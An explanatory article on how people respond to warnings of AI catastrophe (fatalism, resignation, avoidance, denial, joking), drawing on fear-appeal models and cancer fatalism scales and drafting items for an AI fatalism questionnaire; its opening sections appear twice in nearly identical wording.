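# Fatalism, avoidance and denial in response to warnings of AI catastrophe

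## Resignation, avoidance, denial and joking: what the responses are

A doom message is a warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people who hear one give up, while others stop listening, decide it cannot be true, or joke about it. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the early 1950s, mostly to warnings about disease and other health hazards, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that work.

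Two warnings of AI catastrophe reached a very large audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the large first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), backed him the next day. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. A person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is called their p(doom).

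Both men fear later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Hubinger said current models are no extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports.

### Five listeners

Suppose that five fictional people hear about this on the evening news. Ruth had planned to go to a public meeting on AI that week, but she stays home because, she tells her sister, it is coming whatever anyone does. Her belief that nothing anyone does can change the outcome is fatalism. Giving up the effort because it seems useless is resignation. A fatalist may still go to the meeting out of duty, and someone who isn't a fatalist may skip it because they are tired. Identifying resignation therefore requires evidence that a person dropped or never began an effort, and that they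 thought it pointless. Ruth gave her reason. If she hadn't, an investigator would have needed to know that she had planned to go, and to find out whether a believable account of what the meeting could achieve would have persuaded her to go.

Tomas switches the radio off at the word "extinction" and later mutes the word on his phone. If he does this to keep the threat out of mind and feel less afraid, it is defensive avoidance. It is also information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something one could easily learn, but that term covers other motives too, and Tomas may be bored. If he turned off alarming reports about AI more readily than dull ones of the same length, that would be evidence of fear. Asking him would be less useful because, as the communication researcher Kim Witte pointed out in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people who are defensively avoiding a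 threat will not know it. In her studies of AIDS messages, she asked students whether the message had made them want to think about AIDS, then checked their answers against a list of the thoughts they had had and a memory test.

Gareth says the whole thing is a sales pitch. This may be motivated disbelief, which means rejecting a claim because accepting it would be unpleasant, or it may be ordinary doubt. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the statements could reflect marketing pressures as AI companies prepare for possible stock market debuts. Hall gave a reason for her doubt, and she also said she was shocked by the warnings. We can't tell from Gareth's words alone whether he has a reason. It would be a sign of motivated disbelief if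 he accepted evidence of a certain quality for pleasant news but rejected evidence of the same quality for frightening news.

Lena forwards a joke that Tom's Hardware actually published. The subheading of its article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put Hubinger's figure slightly below the Jets' odds of making the 2026 playoffs. Gallows humor is joking about a grave threat by people who themselves face it, and on Hubinger's account everyone faces this one. Showing that the joke serves to keep fear down would take further evidence, for instance that Lena took the warning seriously and felt calmer after joking about it. *LMFAO! Humor as a response to fear* (Abril, Szczypka and Emery, 2017) studied humor as one of the ways people handled their fear of a 2012 American anti-smoking campaign. But a subeditor may joke to attract readers, without being afraid.

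Omar, the fifth, writes to his representative in Congress in support of the AI Kill Switch Act. According to CBS News, this bipartisan bill, introduced in the House in July 2026, would give Congress the authority to switch off AI models that threaten the public. Real people did much the same. Darren Jones, a former British minister, answered the warnings with an open letter to the prime minister calling for a multinational treaty on safe AI development.

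### Danger control and fear control

The psychologist Howard Leventhal's distinction between danger control and fear control describes the difference between Omar and a frightened Tomas. In 1970 he proposed that people respond to a threatening message in both ways at once, an idea summarized in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014). In danger control, people assess the threat, consider what would reduce it, and act. In fear control, they manage the feeling by avoiding the subject or dulling their awareness of the danger, without reducing the danger itself. Leventhal held that the two processes are separate in principle but can compete, so a message persuades when danger control dominates and fails when fear control does.

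Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) sets out the extended parallel process model, which predicts whether people will respond to a warning mainly with danger control or with fear control. In the model, a person first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Perceived threat determines how strongly they react, and perceived efficacy determines the direction. High perceived threat should lead to danger control if perceived efficacy is also high, and to fear control if it is low. Fear control takes the form of avoidance, denial, or anger at the source of the message for trying to manipulate them.

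Witte calls the point where the threat begins to outweigh the sense that something can be done the critical point. People with great confidence in the remedy never reach it, however alarming the message, while people with none are past it at once. Those in the middle cope with the danger until the threat outgrows their confidence in the remedy, then give up on the danger and manage their fear instead. Witte's formula for this is perceived efficacy minus perceived threat. In one of her examples, a person scores 22 on four questions about the threat of AIDS and 7 on four questions about condoms, which gives −15 and a prediction of fear control. With an efficacy score of 23 and the same threat score, the result is +1 and a prediction of danger control. On this account, a warning that raises the listener's p(doom) and offers nothing to do moves him toward fear control.

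The formula cannot be used to count how many people are in fear control, because in her studies Witte first standardized the scores, measuring each person's threat and efficacy against the group average. The differences between the two scores therefore average zero in any sample, and roughly half the people must fall below the line, whether the group is calm or terrified. Her two samples split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.

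## Resignation, avoidance, denial and joking: what the responses are

A doom message is a warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people respond by giving up, some stop listening, some decide the warning cannot be true, and some joke about it. Psychologists have studied these kinds of reactions since the early 1950s, mostly to warnings about disease and other health hazards, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that work.

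Two warnings of AI catastrophe reached a very large audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the large first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), backed him the next day. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. A person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is called their p(doom).

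Hubinger said that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon fears later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

### Five listeners

Suppose that five fictional people hear about this on the evening news. Ruth had planned to go to a public meeting on AI that week, but she stays home because, she tells her sister, it is coming whatever anyone does. That belief is fatalism. Staying home for that reason is resignation, which means giving up effort because it seems useless. A fatalist may still go to the meeting out of duty, and someone who is merely tired may skip it. Identifying resignation therefore takes evidence both that a person's effort dropped or never began and that the person thought it pointless.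 If Ruth had not given her reason, an investigator would have needed to know that she had planned to go, and to find out whether a believable account of what the meeting could achieve would have persuaded her to go.

Tomas switches the radio off at the word "extinction" and later mutes the word on his phone. This is defensive avoidance if he does it to keep the threat out of mind and so feel less afraid. It is also information avoidance, the choice not to learn something that is easily available, but that term covers other motives too, and Tomas may just be bored. If he turned off alarming reports about AI more readily than dull ones of the same length, that would be evidence of fear. Asking him would be less useful, because people who are defensively avoiding a threat will not know it, as the communication researcher Kim Witte pointed out in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995). In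 her studies of AIDS messages, she used a questionnaire about what students had wanted to do when they read the message, and checked that measure against a thought-listing task and a memory test.

Gareth says the whole thing is a sales pitch. This may be ordinary doubt, or it may be motivated disbelief, which means rejecting a claim because accepting it would be unpleasant rather than because of the evidence. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested to the BBC that some of the statements could reflect marketing pressures as AI companies prepare for possible stock market debuts, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. Hall, who also said the warnings shocked her, gave a reason for her suspicion, but Gareth's words alone don't show whether he has one. It would be a sign of motivated disbelief if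 he accepted evidence of a certain quality when the news was pleasant but rejected evidence of the same quality when the news was frightening.

Lena forwards a real joke from Tom's Hardware, whose article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* ran under a subheading that put the figure slightly below the Jets' odds of making the 2026 playoffs. Gallows humor is joking about a grave threat by people who themselves face it, and on Hubinger's account everyone faces this one. Showing that the joke serves to keep fear down would take more than the joke itself, for instance evidence that Lena took the warning seriously and felt calmer after joking about it. A subeditor may also joke to attract readers, without being afraid. *LMFAO! Humor as a response to fear* (Abril, Szczypka and Emery, 2017) studied humor among the ways people handled their fear of a 2012 American anti-smoking campaign.

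Omar, the fifth, writes to his representative in Congress in support of the AI Kill Switch Act. According to CBS News, this bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public. Outside the thought experiment, Darren Jones, a former British minister, similarly wrote an open letter to the prime minister calling for a multinational treaty on safe AI development.

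### Danger control and fear control

Two terms from the psychologist Howard Leventhal, danger control and fear control, describe the difference between Omar and a frightened Tomas. In 1970 he proposed that people respond to a threatening message both by thinking and by feeling, as Shen and Dillard summarize in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (2014). In danger control, the person considers the threat and what would reduce it, then acts. In fear control, the person manages the feeling by avoiding the subject or dulling his awareness of the danger, without reducing the danger itself. Leventhal held that the two processes are separate in principle but can compete, so a message persuades when danger control dominates and fails when fear control does.

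Witte set out the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to predict whether danger control or fear control would dominate. In the model, a person first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Perceived threat determines how strongly they react, and perceived efficacy determines the kind of reaction. When the threat seems high, high efficacy should lead to danger control and low efficacy to fear control, in the form of avoidance, denial, or anger at a message they see as manipulative.

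Witte calls the point where the threat begins to outweigh the sense that a remedy exists the critical point. People with great confidence in the remedy never reach it, however alarming the message, while people with no confidence pass it at once. Those in the middle try to deal with the danger (danger control) until the threat grows too large for their confidence in the remedy, and then they turn to managing their fear (fear control). Witte's formula for this is perceived efficacy minus perceived threat. In one of her examples, a person scores 22 on four questions about the threat of AIDS and 7 on four questions about condoms, which gives −15 and predicts fear control. If the efficacy score were 23 instead, the result would be +1, which predicts danger control. On this account, a warning that raises listeners' p(doom) without offering them anything to do pushes them toward fear control.

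Nobody can use the formula to count how many people are in fear control, though. In her two pilot studies, Witte standardized the scores, measuring each person's threat and efficacy against the group average. The differences between the two scores therefore average zero in any sample, and about half the people will usually fall below zero, whether the group is calm or terrified. Her two samples split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.

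Applying the model to AI instead of AIDS raises further difficulties. A condom protects the people who use it, but nobody can protect himself alone from an AI that escapes human control. Responses to AI therefore depend on collective efficacy, the belief that people together can carry out a remedy that works, which Witte's questions do not cover. She also counts angry protest by the neighbors of a nuclear reactor as fear control, but where the remedy is political, protest may be the most direct form of danger control. Her reactor example does suggest that people near a hazard they dread want remedies more than information about the risk. She cites an opinion poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, in which on average 11% wanted information about the risk of accidents, 40% about measures to protect the public in an accident, and a further 43% about prevention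 and the consequences of exposure.

The milder half of the model has held up. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. Messages without a statement that the remedy works or that the audience can carry it out were less effective than those with one, but they did not backfire. Shen and Dillard similarly conclude from earlier meta-analyses that threat and efficacy have separate effects. They find no evidence that the effect of a greater threat depends on efficacy, which is the interaction on which Witte's model rests.

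These averages don't rule out responses like those of Ruth, Tomas, Gareth and Lena. The outcomes that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled do not include avoidance or denial, and a message can influence most of an audience even if some people, like Tomas, turn off the radio. Only 71 of their 248 studies measured fear directly. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), which tested the model on COVID-19, did measure avoidance. People with a weaker sense of efficacy showed more fear control, as Witte predicts, but fear itself was either unrelated to fear control or associated with less of it. Perhaps fear does not cause avoidance, or perhaps avoidance reduces fear, so that people who have put the virus out of mind report little of it.

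### Fatalism against pessimism

In Witte's terms, fatalism is a belief about efficacy. Pessimism, the belief that a bad outcome is likely, is a belief about the threat, and a pessimist may still think that action could change the outcome. One way to tell them apart is to ask people how likely catastrophe is if governments and companies make a serious effort to prevent it, and how likely it is if they make none. A fatalist would give the same probability in both cases, while a pessimist might give very different ones.

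Suppose Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% whether or not the effort happens, so her p(doom) is 60%. Omar puts it at 20% with the effort and 70% without, and thinks the effort has a one in five chance of happening. His p(doom) is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70%, which is also 60%. A poll after the September warnings that asked only for p(doom) would have recorded the same answer for both.

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
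|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe likely | Pessimist, no fatalist: "It will probably go badly, and a ban could still stop it" | Pessimist and fatalist: "It will go badly and nothing will help" |
| Catastrophe unlikely | Neither: "It will probably be fine, and good rules would make it safer" | Fatalist, no pessimist: "It will probably be fine, and if not, nobody could have stopped it" |

Coxon's public statements are pessimistic. He told the Wall Street Journal that the world is heading toward some of the most aggressive scenarios, and he does not believe that the industry is on track to stop a global race. But International Business Times reports that he also floated a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which a fatalist would have no reason to propose. Some AI safety researchers keep working to prevent a catastrophe that they think is nearly certain, the stance Eliezer Yudkowsky takes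 in his post "Death with Dignity". A person with a low p(doom) can also be a fatalist. Someone who puts the risk at 5% whether or not anyone works to reduce it is as much a fatalist as Ruth.

Suppose that a million letters, each counting equally, would bring about the effort, which cuts the risk by 50 percentage points. Omar's letter would then cut the risk by 0.00005 of a point. He can correctly say that his letter will change almost nothing without being a fatalist. Ruth thinks that even the million letters would change nothing. Both could agree with the statement "There is nothing I can do about AI", so it is a poor test of fatalism.

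Apathy and ignorance are different again. An apathetic person may think the danger is real and preventable but not care. An ignorant person has not heard of it or does not know how serious it is. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and inexpensive and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but the public barely responded. Witte attributes this to low perceived threat, because people underestimated how serious radon was and believed that their own homes had less of it than average. Those who thought it was a likely problem in their own home were more inclined to test. Her explanation does not involve fatalism, and telling these people how well the remedy works would not have addressed their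 reasons for not testing.

### What inaction leaves open

If 98 of every 100 people who heard Hubinger's figure wrote to no legislator, Ruth, Tomas, Gareth and Lena could all be among the 98. So could people who did not care, had never heard of the AI Kill Switch Act, had good reasons to think 10% was too high, had worked out what one letter is worth, or meant to write next week. One person can also respond in more than one way. Lena may post her joke and write to her senator on the same day.

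What people say only partly shows which response they are having. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, a study of 16 focus groups, coded a remark as fear control if the speaker denied that the warning was valid, said it would have no effect, or thought it was meant to manipulate. By those rules, Wendy Hall's comment about stock market debuts is fear control, although she had an argument for what she said.

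A better test is to change one belief and see whether behavior changes. A random half of the listeners hear the warning with a credible account of how a law could reduce the risk, and the other half hear only the warning. If more people in the first group write letters, a low sense of efficacy was holding some people back. If the numbers are equal, the account may have failed to convince, or people may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as disbelief, indifference or lack of time. Even a letter does not prove danger control, since Omar may have written his mainly to calm his nerves.

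## Fatalism scales from cancer and health research, and how to adapt them to AI

Most researchers who study fatalism measure it with a scale. People agree or disagree with a set of statements, called items, and their answers add up to a score. Much of this work concerns cancer. Researchers have meant very different things by fatalism. Esparza, Wiebe and Quiñones (2014), in *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish*, count 51 scales used to measure it. Some of these measure pessimism or learned helplessness under another name, and some were written for a single study.

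### The Powe Fatalism Inventory

In the 1990s, the nursing researcher Barbara Powe developed one of the most widely used scales, the Powe Fatalism Inventory. It has 15 statements about cancer, such as "I believe if someone gets cancer, it was meant to be". *Beliefs, fear and awareness of women about breast cancer* scores one point for each statement a respondent agrees with, so totals run from 0 to 15. The statements mix the idea that cancer is predetermined with pessimism, fear, and the belief that a diagnosis means death.

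Researchers usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 as answers to different items correlate more strongly. Powe's inventory and its offshoots score well on it. *Beliefs, fear and awareness of women about breast cancer* reports an alpha of 0.79. In Ghana, *Multilevel factors associated with clinical breast examination uptake among women* reports 0.78 for an 11-item version with yes-or-no answers. In Kenya, *Effectiveness of a community-based health education intervention on prostate cancer fatalism* reports 0.87 for 11 items with five possible answers each.

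It is less clear whether the items all measure the same thing. Keller, Toriola and Schneider (2024), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Powe Fatalism Inventory*, gave the 15 items to 400 American women aged 50 to 64 and found two factors, or groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Six items formed a predetermination factor and nine a pessimism factor. The Ghanaian researchers divided their 11 items into four subscales. *Fatalism Revisited* (2015) tested a modified version on African American women with breast cancer and found only five items with strong properties, and those five did not cover every defining feature of fatalism. *Cancer fear and fatalism among ethnic minority women in the United Kingdom* used just two of Powe's statements: that a person who is meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do, and that "If someone has cancer, it is already too late to get treated".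 The correlation between the answers was only 0.19, so a woman's belief in one statement was only weakly related to her belief in the other.

Some items in these scales do not measure fatalism. The Korean scale in *Factor structure and internal reliability of cultural belief scales* includes the statement that getting checked for colorectal cancer makes people scared that they have it. This statement is about fear, and respondents may have other people's fear in mind. Someone could agree with it and still book a test.

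Powe's 1995 study and a 2001 study by Mayo, Ureda and Parker linked higher fatalism to less cancer screening. Both findings are correlations. Fatalism may keep people from getting screened, but people who have never been screened may also come to believe that screening is pointless, or poverty may cause both.

### Three statements in a national survey

The US Health Information National Trends Survey (HINTS) gave researchers a much larger sample. In its first wave, in 2003, interviewers called random telephone numbers and questioned 6,369 adults. Jeff Niederdeppe and Andrea Gurmankin Levy analyzed the answers in 2007, and Patient Care's *Fatalism About Cancer Prevention May Prove Fatal* (2007) describes what they did. They took agreement with three statements as components of fatalism, each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

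| Statement | What they took it to show | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| "It seems like almost everything causes cancer" | Pessimism | 47.1% |
| "There's not much people can do to lower their chances of getting cancer" | Helplessness | 27% |
| There are so many recommendations that "it's hard to know which ones to follow" | Confusion | 71.5% |

Only the statement about lowering one's chances comes close to fatalism in the sense of believing that action makes no difference. The share of American adults who counted as fatalists in 2003 was about a quarter, about half or nearly three quarters, depending on the statement used.

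Niederdeppe and Levy compared the answers with three habits that lower the risk of cancer: weekly exercise, not smoking, and eating five or more servings of fruit and vegetables a day. People with fatalistic beliefs were less likely to have each habit, even after adjustment for race and ethnicity, education, income and employment. Niederdeppe and Levy warned that people who smoke or don't exercise may adopt fatalistic beliefs to justify their behavior, which would produce the same pattern. The response rate was also only about 34%. *Relationship between fatalistic cancer beliefs* later reported that, among adults with no history of cancer, each extra point of fatalism was associated with 30% higher odds of risky health behavior, but that survey also cannot show which came first.

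*The role of sex and rurality in cancer fatalistic beliefs*, which used a 2017 telephone survey of 895 adults in north-central Florida, even linked one of the statements to more screening. Women who agreed that everything seems to cause cancer had about three times the odds of having had a mammogram. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 9.51), but the result makes sense, because a woman who sees causes of cancer everywhere may have more reason to get checked.

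Other researchers have also changed the wording of the items they borrowed. *Examining the Role of Information Behavior*, a Chinese survey, dropped the statement about recommendations and added "When I think about cancer, I automatically think about death". It also changed "not much people can do to lower their chances" to "not much I can do to lower my chances". This last change matters little for cancer, because people mostly lower their own risk through individual action, but it would completely change the item's meaning for AI.

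### The scale of Shen, Condit and Wright

In 2009 the communication researchers Lijiang Shen, Celeste Condit and Lindsay Wright published a fatalism scale that is not tied to one disease. They defined fatalism as a set of health beliefs with three parts, predetermination, luck and pessimism, and wrote 20 items to measure them. Esparza and colleagues quote one of the luck items, "I will get diseases if I am unlucky". Respondents choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a web-based national survey of 1,218 people, the three parts correlated closely enough for the researchers to treat them as one underlying belief, and alpha for the whole scale was 0.88.

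To check that the scale measured fatalism, they compared scores with the belief that genes determine health, how much people thought a change of lifestyle would benefit them, and whether people intended to live healthily. The relationships were as expected, but they are correlations within one survey, and an intention to eat better is weaker evidence than a change of diet. In *On measurement instruments for fatalism*, Shen and Condit later argued that the three beliefs apply to life in organizations as well as to health, which would make the scale easier to adapt to other subjects.

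Others disagree that fatalism is one thing. Esparza's team built its measure on an earlier analysis by Esparza of 239 items from 29 scales. The items fell into five groups: a core belief that events are fixed in advance, helplessness, internal control (reverse-scored), luck and divine control. Helplessness and divine control correlated at only 0.05, so a person's belief that God controls the future barely predicts whether they feel helpless. Another 108 items fit none of the five groups. The team then wrote new items in English and Spanish at the same time and tested them on 791 students in El Paso, Texas, most of them Hispanic. The resulting Multidimensional Fatalism Measure has 30 items and gives five separate scores. Two of its statements, quoted in *Evaluating Fatalism Among Breast Cancer Survivors in a Heterogeneous Hispanic Population*, would need little change for other subjects: "I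 feel that nothing I can do will change things" and "some people are simply born lucky".

### Poverty, realism and talk

Critics argue that high scores on these scales often reflect poverty rather than fatalism. Suppose an uninsured woman's mother and aunt were both diagnosed late and died within months. If she agrees that it is already too late once someone has cancer, she is accurately describing her family's experience, but her answer counts as fatalism. A health department that trusts the scale may then send her leaflets about positive thinking when she needs a clinic she can afford.

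A good deal of evidence fits this. Niederdeppe and Levy found that respondents without a college degree were more likely than graduates to agree with each of the three statements. *Beliefs about the effects of health behaviors on cancer risk* notes that Americans with lower socioeconomic status have less access to care and healthy food and more exposure to carcinogens, so their cancer risk really is harder to lower. In The ASCO Post's *Study finds that compared to urban residents rural residents are more likely*, researchers who found more fatalism in rural areas than in cities said that cancer centers should ask whether how they distribute resources encourages these beliefs. Niederdeppe and Levy controlled for income and employment, but Patient Care's list of their controls does not include insurance or distance to a clinic.

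On some items, an accurate answer also counts as fatalistic. For example, there are many recommendations about preventing cancer, and a well-informed person may find it hard to choose among them.

Another criticism is that people may make fatalistic remarks for reasons other than believing them. Keeley, Wright and Condit (2009) found that fatalistic talk can serve to manage stress or save face. Condit and Wright also helped build the 20-item scale that year. A man who tells his friends "when it's your time, it's your time" may be calming himself before a biopsy or excusing his smoking, and in both cases he may know that treatment and quitting are effective. If such remarks carry over into questionnaire answers, the score will overstate how many people have given up.

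Defenders of the scales have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Straughan and Seow (1998), in *Fatalism Reconceptualized*, argue that a woman's social circumstances affect how fatalistic she is, that fatalism lowers her confidence that she can act (self-efficacy), and that lower confidence makes screening less acceptable to her. They developed a seven-item index and tested it in a community survey of women aged 50 to 65, asking about mammograms, Pap smears, and breast examinations by a clinician and by the woman herself. If they are right, poverty can affect screening partly by making women more fatalistic, so the two explanations are compatible. The associations in HINTS also remained after adjustment for income and education, which suggests that the statements measure more than those two things. And people have less reason to save face in an anonymous questionnaire than in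 a conversation with friends.

These replies show that fatalism could be real and matter, but not how much of any particular score reflects it. One could find out by offering some uninsured women free screening and seeing whether they come. If they do, cost was the main obstacle, however they answered the questions about fate.

The same confusion will arise with AI. Esparza and colleagues describe the sociologist Gabriel Acevedo's distinction between cosmological fatalism, in which people hand control to God or fate, and structural fatalism, a sense of powerlessness in people who have no voice in a system and no way out of it. Structural fatalism fits many people's position on AI very well. Someone in Lisbon who thinks the Portuguese government cannot stop companies in California is probably right. A survey item about "my government" would make Portugal look more fatalistic than the United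 States even if people in both countries had the same view of what the world could do.

### Which cancer items carry over

Anyone who wants to measure fatalism about AI will probably have to build the scale. A limited search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no validated scale of AI fatalism, though one may exist in journals outside that search. Several recent AI scales measure related attitudes that a person could hold without being a fatalist. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) uses three items on whether AI is harmful and three on support for banning advanced forms of it. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) builds on fear of artificial agents and a feeling of human superiority.

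Most items on a cancer fatalism scale can't be adapted by replacing "cancer" with "an AI catastrophe", because cancer affects only some people, while extinction would kill everyone.

| Cancer or health item | What goes wrong with AI | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone "meant to get cancer" will get it whatever they do | One person can be fated to fall ill while his neighbor stays well. Nobody has a separate fate in an extinction | Replace the person with humanity, and drop "meant to" |
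| "There's not much people can do to lower their chances of getting cancer" | People lower their own risk by not smoking. Nobody can lower his own risk of extinction and leave his neighbor's unchanged | Refer to people acting together |
| "I will get diseases if I am unlucky" | Luck separates the sick from the well. An extinction has no lucky survivors | Drop |
| "If someone has cancer, it is already too late to get treated" | Patients get a diagnosis, and survival figures can show whether the belief is true. AI has neither | Make the statement about control over AI, and treat agreement as a belief, not an error |
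| "When I think about cancer, I automatically think about death" | Most people who have just heard a doom message will think of death, because that is its subject | Drop |
| "It seems like almost everything causes cancer" | No counterpart | Drop |

Personal items are the hardest to adapt. Omar could agree with "There is not much I can do to lower my chances of dying in an AI catastrophe" as readily as Ruth could.

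The phrase "meant to" is a problem even in the cancer scales. Someone who is meant to get cancer will, in the ordinary sense of the words, get it, so a respondent who doesn't believe in fate may still agree with such an item as a matter of logic. An AI item such as "If AI is meant to destroy us, it will" would have the same defect.

### Writing the AI items

Adapting a scale begins with a short introduction that tells respondents which risk the questions are about, for example: "Some experts think that advanced AI could one day cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Others think this is very unlikely." Without it, one respondent will be thinking of extinction and another of losing her job. Pollsters face the same wording problem.

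Next come the beliefs to separate. Someone may think that nobody can stop the technology, or that no precaution would prevent the harm, or that his own efforts are useless, or that even a mass movement would get nothing done. In the terms of Witte's model, the belief about precautions concerns response efficacy, and the beliefs about one's own efforts and those of a movement concern self-efficacy and collective efficacy. Three draft items for each might look like this:

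| Belief | Items (R = reverse-scored) |
|---|---|
| Inevitability of the technology | Companies will build AI far more capable than people even if the United States and China both forbid it. / Nobody could stop the development of more powerful AI now. / An agreement between the United States and China could halt the development of more powerful AI. (R) |
| Inevitability of the harm | No rule or precaution would make an AI catastrophe any less likely. / The chance of an AI catastrophe is the same however careful companies are. / Strict safety rules would make an AI catastrophe less likely. (R) |
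| Personal powerlessness | Nothing I do makes any difference to decisions about AI. / It would be pointless for me to contact a politician about AI. / I could help to bring about better decisions on AI. (R) |
| Collective powerlessness | Even if millions of people demanded limits on AI, they would not get them. / Public campaigns have no chance of changing what AI companies do. / If enough people pressed for it, governments would bring AI under control. (R) |

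Respondents answer from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). For reverse-scored items, the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, so a higher score always means a stronger belief. Reversed items are included because some people agree with almost any statement. Someone who answers 5 to both "Nobody could stop the development of more powerful AI now" and the statement that an agreement could halt that development is probably not reading closely.

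Naming the United States and China keeps the respondent's own country out of the answer. The harm items don't state how likely a catastrophe is, because that would measure pessimism rather than fatalism. People who put the risk at zero might still agree that no precaution would lower it, since it can't go any lower. Researchers should therefore also ask for p(doom) and analyze these people separately.

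Each belief gets its own score, from 3 to 15, because a single total would hide the distinctions the items are meant to measure. A respondent who scores 15 on personal powerlessness and 3 on each of the other three beliefs gets a total of 24, and so does someone who mildly rejects all four and scores 6 on each. The first respondent is sure that her own voice makes no difference but believes that governments could solve the problem, while the second has no strong view on any of the four beliefs.

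The separate scores also help identify what might change someone's mind. Ruth, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% with or without a serious effort to prevent it, would score high on inevitability of the harm. A story about a campaign that forced a government to act would not change her mind, because she doubts that the action would help. The same story might persuade someone who thinks that rules would work but that politicians will never pass them.

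Twelve items are a minimum, and a researcher should start with more because some will probably be dropped. Esparza's two experts each wrote 20 items per factor, and the best were then chosen statistically. Before that stage, it helps to interview a few dozen people and ask them to explain each statement in their own words. *Examining the Impact of Selected Sociodemographic Factors and Cancer-Related Fatalistic Beliefs* reports that the HINTS team did this and then tested the questions on 172 adults. For an AI scale, such interviews might show that some people take "limits on AI" to mean limits on their own use of a chatbot.

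### What Cronbach's alpha measures

After a pilot survey, most researchers compute alpha. The formula compares the variance of each item with the variance of the total score:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

where k is the number of items. Suppose that a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1, and that every pair of items has a covariance of 0.4. (Covariance measures how far two answers rise and fall together. With variances of 1, it equals the correlation.) The variance of the total is the four item variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. There are six pairs, so this is 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.4 = 8.8. Then

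alpha = 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8) = 4/3 × 0.545 ≈ 0.73.

If the items had nothing in common, the covariances would be zero, the total would have a variance of 4, and alpha would be 0. Many researchers accept an alpha of 0.70 or higher, so these four items would pass.

Alpha also rises when a scale gets longer, even if the items are no better. Eight items with the same covariances give 0.84, and twenty give 0.93, the same as the 20 Korean cancer items. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only fairly loosely related. *Beliefs and Information Seeking in Patients With Cancer in Southwest China* used five items instead of the usual three because five gave an alpha above 0.70. One of the five was "In adults, cancer is more common than heart disease", which is a question of fact. Alpha was 0.75, which five items reach when their average correlation is about 0.38. Three items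 with the same average correlation would reach only about 0.64, so the extra length could explain the higher alpha without the scale measuring fatalism any better.

A good alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. A scale could have two items on personal powerlessness and two on collective powerlessness, with a covariance of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between items from different pairs. The six covariances would add up to 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.4, the same as if each were 0.4, so the variance of the total is again 8.8 and alpha is again 0.73. A researcher who looked only at alpha would add the four answers together and miss that many people felt powerless alone but not together.

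Alpha also doesn't show what the statements measure, even if they all measure a single thing. Four statements about feeling gloomy would correlate well with each other, and so would four about distrust of politicians. "Even if millions of people demanded limits on AI, they would not get them" could easily measure cynicism about government in general rather than fatalism about AI. Four nearly identical statements would have the highest alpha but would cover the least of what the scale is meant to measure.

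### Testing whether the scale measures fatalism

Factor analysis, which was used to find two groups among Powe's items, can show whether the AI items fall into the four intended groups. Researchers should find the groups in one sample and confirm them in another, as Esparza's team did when it split its students into samples of 400 and 391. If the items on the technology's inevitability and those on collective powerlessness don't form separate groups, researchers should merge them.

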